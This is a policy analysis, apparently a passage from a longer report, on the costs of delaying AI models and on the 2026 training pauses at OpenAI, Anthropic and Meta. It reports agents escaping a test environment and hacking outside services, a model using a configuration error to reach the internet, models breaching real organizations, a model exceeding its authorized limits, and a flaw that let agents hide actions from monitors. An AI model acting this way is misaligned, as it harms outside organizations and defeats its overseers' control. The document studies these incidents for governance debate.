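The cost of a delay depends mainly on how much of Anthropic's growth comes from new models and whether the company can catch up afterwards. The table gives three rough estimates, based on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Each compares revenue over the next four quarters with and without a three-month delay to a major model. The quarterly growth rate of 47% is from the second quarter to the third.

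| Assumption | Revenue without a delay | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 47% a quarter halves for one quarter, then revenue catches up completely | $195 billion | $4 billion |
| Growth of 20% a quarter stops for one quarter, then resumes at the same rate | $110 billion | $18 billion |
| Growth of 47% a quarter stops for one quarter, then resumes at the same rate | $195 billion | $62 billion |

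The last estimate is probably much too high. It assumes that Anthropic would win no extra business from its existing models during the delay, and that without the delay it would keep growing at an extraordinary rate, although growth had already slowed from about 145% a quarter to 47%. The first estimate may be too low, because some customers who leave during a delay may never return.

A loss of $18 billion would be only about 7% of the $249 billion that Anthropic had after the listing. A company owned entirely by its founders would lose the same revenue, and they would bear the whole loss instead of sharing it with outside investors. But founders who thought a model was dangerous might accept that loss, and Anthropic could afford it once or twice.

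### Safety measures and the competition to automate research

Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, TechCentral.ie reports. Like the other warnings in its prospectus, this one doesn't show how large the effect would be. But it describes pressure from rivals, which the founders' votes do not prevent.

Some safety measures also reduce revenue directly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that it later found were breaking its rules. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so acting faster reduces its revenue.

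Safety can also attract customers. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software company founder interviewed by Observer, argues that businesses need AI systems they can trust, because unreliable or unsafe results can be very costly. But he thinks Anthropic "cannot afford to fall too far behind" while it takes more care. Customers also have more reason to pay for a reliable coding assistant than for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

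Anthropic's plan to use AI to build better AI gives it another reason to hurry. According to Mowshowitz, "closing the loop" in this way is the core of its business plan. If each model helps develop the next, a lab that starts a few months late may fall further behind with every generation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at least two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work.

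Under this plan, some delays would set Anthropic back more than others. If it withheld a finished model from customers but still used it for research, it would lose sales without slowing work on the next model. If it stopped training a model, or judged it too dangerous for its own staff to use, it would also lose the model's help with research.

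## The pauses of 2026: who slowed down and why

Delay is expensive, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back some of their AI work in 2026. These cases are the best evidence against the view that labs must race. The table shows what each company held back and who controlled the company at the time.

| | Reason | What stopped | How long | Who had control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents attacked other companies | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Nonprofit board |
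| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Nonprofit board |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its limits in tests | Public release planned for October | Shelved | Nonprofit board |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into other organizations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training | Several weeks | Board, with the trust electing a majority |
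| Meta, Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Launch | Unclear | Zuckerberg |
| Anthropic, November | Precaution | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Co-founders, with the trust electing most directors |

### OpenAI's three decisions

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules treat as especially dangerous.

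OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

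OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the model use it checks. OpenAI will keep using that compute after a pause ends, while a rival that monitors less can use more of its chips for research.

The next pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

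Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 11 days was enough. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, a review by the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

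Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Shelving it may have cost OpenAI more sales than the training pauses did, because the model was nearly ready. But GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and Mowshowitz was soon looking ahead to a version 6.2. OpenAI may therefore have replaced the model instead of waiting until it was safe.

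### Anthropic and Meta in the summer

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic still finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The pause may have delayed these models, but it was much narrower than a halt to frontier development.

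Much less is known about Meta's delay. In mid-September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had postponed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. A company with a late product has an obvious reason to say it delayed out of caution, so his account is weak evidence without details of what Meta found or changed.

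### Anthropic's delay after its listing

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced another delay, in which the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

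He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its staff's use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Dozens of technical employees moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 were due to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

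Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the pause delays the next model by six weeks, the moderate scenario in the previous section implies about $9 billion in lost revenue over a year. The actual loss could be lower, since smaller research projects continued and Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

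Investors did not visibly punish the company. Its shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's trading can't show that investors welcomed the delay. But it doesn't support the fear that the stock market will force a listed lab to hurry.

The delay also went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus, which he took to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

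Even so, Anthropic restrained itself much less than it wanted the law to restrain everyone. It adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Fear of losing a shareholder vote cannot explain the difference, because the co-founders had enough votes to withstand shareholders who objected to a 90-day wait. Anthropic's fear of falling behind rivals could explain it, although the company may also have wanted to try a short wait first.

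### Was insulation the reason?

The pauses are consistent with the argument for insulating labs from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were unlisted in the summer, and Zuckerberg held a majority of Meta's votes, so none of their leaders had to fear a revolt by public shareholders. Anthropic's co-founders controlled the general vote by the time they announced the November delay. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's successful listing increased the pressure on OpenAI to go public.

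But there is no good comparison. Google and xAI were also under founder control, so public shareholders could not outvote the leaders of any of the main American labs. A lab whose shareholders could dismiss its chief executive might have paused too.

The timing of the summer pauses suggests that security incidents caused them. OpenAI had the same kind of board before and after the attack on Hugging Face, but stopped training only after it. A company owned by impatient investors might have done the same, because continuing would have risked lawsuits, lost customers and another attack. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at around the same time despite being controlled differently, as one would expect if race pressure comes mainly from rivals.

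Anthropic's November delay is better evidence for insulation because no accident forced it. However, Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposes new laws. He called Anthropic's measures "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". A company that asks lawmakers to slow its industry is more persuasive if it has already slowed down. Anthropic was also well funded, so it could afford a short delay.

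The known pauses in training lasted from 11 days to several weeks, less than the few months that usually separate the leading labs. They show that a lab can stop briefly and keep its place, but not whether any founder would accept a delay long enough to lose it.

### A promise to slow down and a doubling of speed

On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports this promise alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

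METR published that finding on 5 November after 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. On an index that combines many tests of ability, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true speed-up in well-defined tasks could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

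METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

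The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also have to rely heavily on METR's judgment, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but this means competition makes it harder for outsiders to check how fast a lab is moving.

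METR finished its work three weeks before Amodei made his promise, so its finding does not prove that he broke it. He also did not promise to return to the old speed. In an interview the day he made the promise, he compared Anthropic to a driver who used to go 60 miles per hour, could now go 200, and would choose 90. That is still 1.5 times the old speed, which is within METR's range.

The six-week delay is small by comparison. If a lab improves its models at 1.9 times the old rate but makes no progress for six weeks of the year, it still averages about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic continued its smaller projects, so its progress would slow less than that.

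Anthropic's safety policy may already call for a stronger response. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### Asking every lab to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists several criticisms, including that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. But a lab that stopped alone would leave its rivals free to continue.

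Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), sets out three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

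Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, whose presence does not slow a lab down but could help rivals trust an agreement. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express explains why this matters by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so someone has to check from inside.

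The labs have not given evaluators everything Amodei described. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are getting less than full employee-like access because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions METR's independence because METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

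Altman replied to the September essay by promising that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but proposed no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

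Altman, who has no voting majority, made a more specific promise than Musk or Zuckerberg, who each have one. If secure control mattered most for cooperation, we would expect the opposite. But Altman may have had more reason to reassure the public, because OpenAI's agents had caused the worst of the summer's incidents.

Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. If Amodei is right, competition for researchers can make rivals more careful, even if it also speeds them up.

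### The White House accord and antitrust law

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. These measures could help expose unsafe practices, but they do not set a common pace for the companies. Trump had said that "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

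An agreement between labs to slow down could also break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Suppose five labs agreed to delay every new model by 90 days. Customers would wait longer for better products, and no lab could win business by releasing sooner. The labs might have a good safety reason, but the deal would resemble a cartel's agreement to restrict supply. Even if a court would allow it, fear of prosecution could deter labs from making it. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law permits.

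Founder control does not remove this obstacle, because antitrust law binds a founder with 80% of the votes as much as a chief executive with none. Governments could grant labs an exemption, or impose the same delay on every lab so that no private agreement is necessary.

Amodei takes the second approach in his November essay. He proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. He also proposes powers to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

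The American Conservative objects that such rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors, which could not afford to comply. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposals would apply only to frontier companies. This would spare small firms at first, but the costs might still discourage them from trying to reach the frontier.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but does not want to trust the head of the company winning that race with so much power. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

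### Can rivals trust a founder nobody can outvote?

If Zuckerberg agreed to delay Meta's models for a year, shareholders could complain and sell, but they could not replace him with someone who would cancel the delay. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman, and his successor might not feel bound by his agreements. Rivals might therefore find it safer to rely on Zuckerberg's promise than on Altman's.

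But shareholders could not remove Zuckerberg for breaking the agreement either, so a rival has to trust his judgment for as long as it lasts, including after a competitor releases a better model or Meta's advertising profits fall.

An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out. In the earlier example from the theory of cooperation, a lab should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that investors will force the rival to break the agreement and, if they don't, a 20% chance that its founder will choose to break it. The agreement then has a 64% chance of surviving, just below the two-thirds threshold. Founder control removes the threat from investors and raises the chance to 80%. But if the founder becomes more willing to cheat because nobody can object, and the risk of cheating rises from 20% to 35%, the agreement's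 chance of surviving falls to 65%, which is below the threshold again.

Founder control therefore helps most when investors are more likely than founders to break a promise. But competition can also push founders to break one. In February, Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

A founder could make a promise more credible by giving up some control, for example by letting independent directors block a release until outside evaluators had finished their work. Rivals would then have less need to trust the founder, but they would have to trust the directors to resist pressure. In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman and agreed to reinstate him within a week, under pressure from the company's staff and its largest investor.
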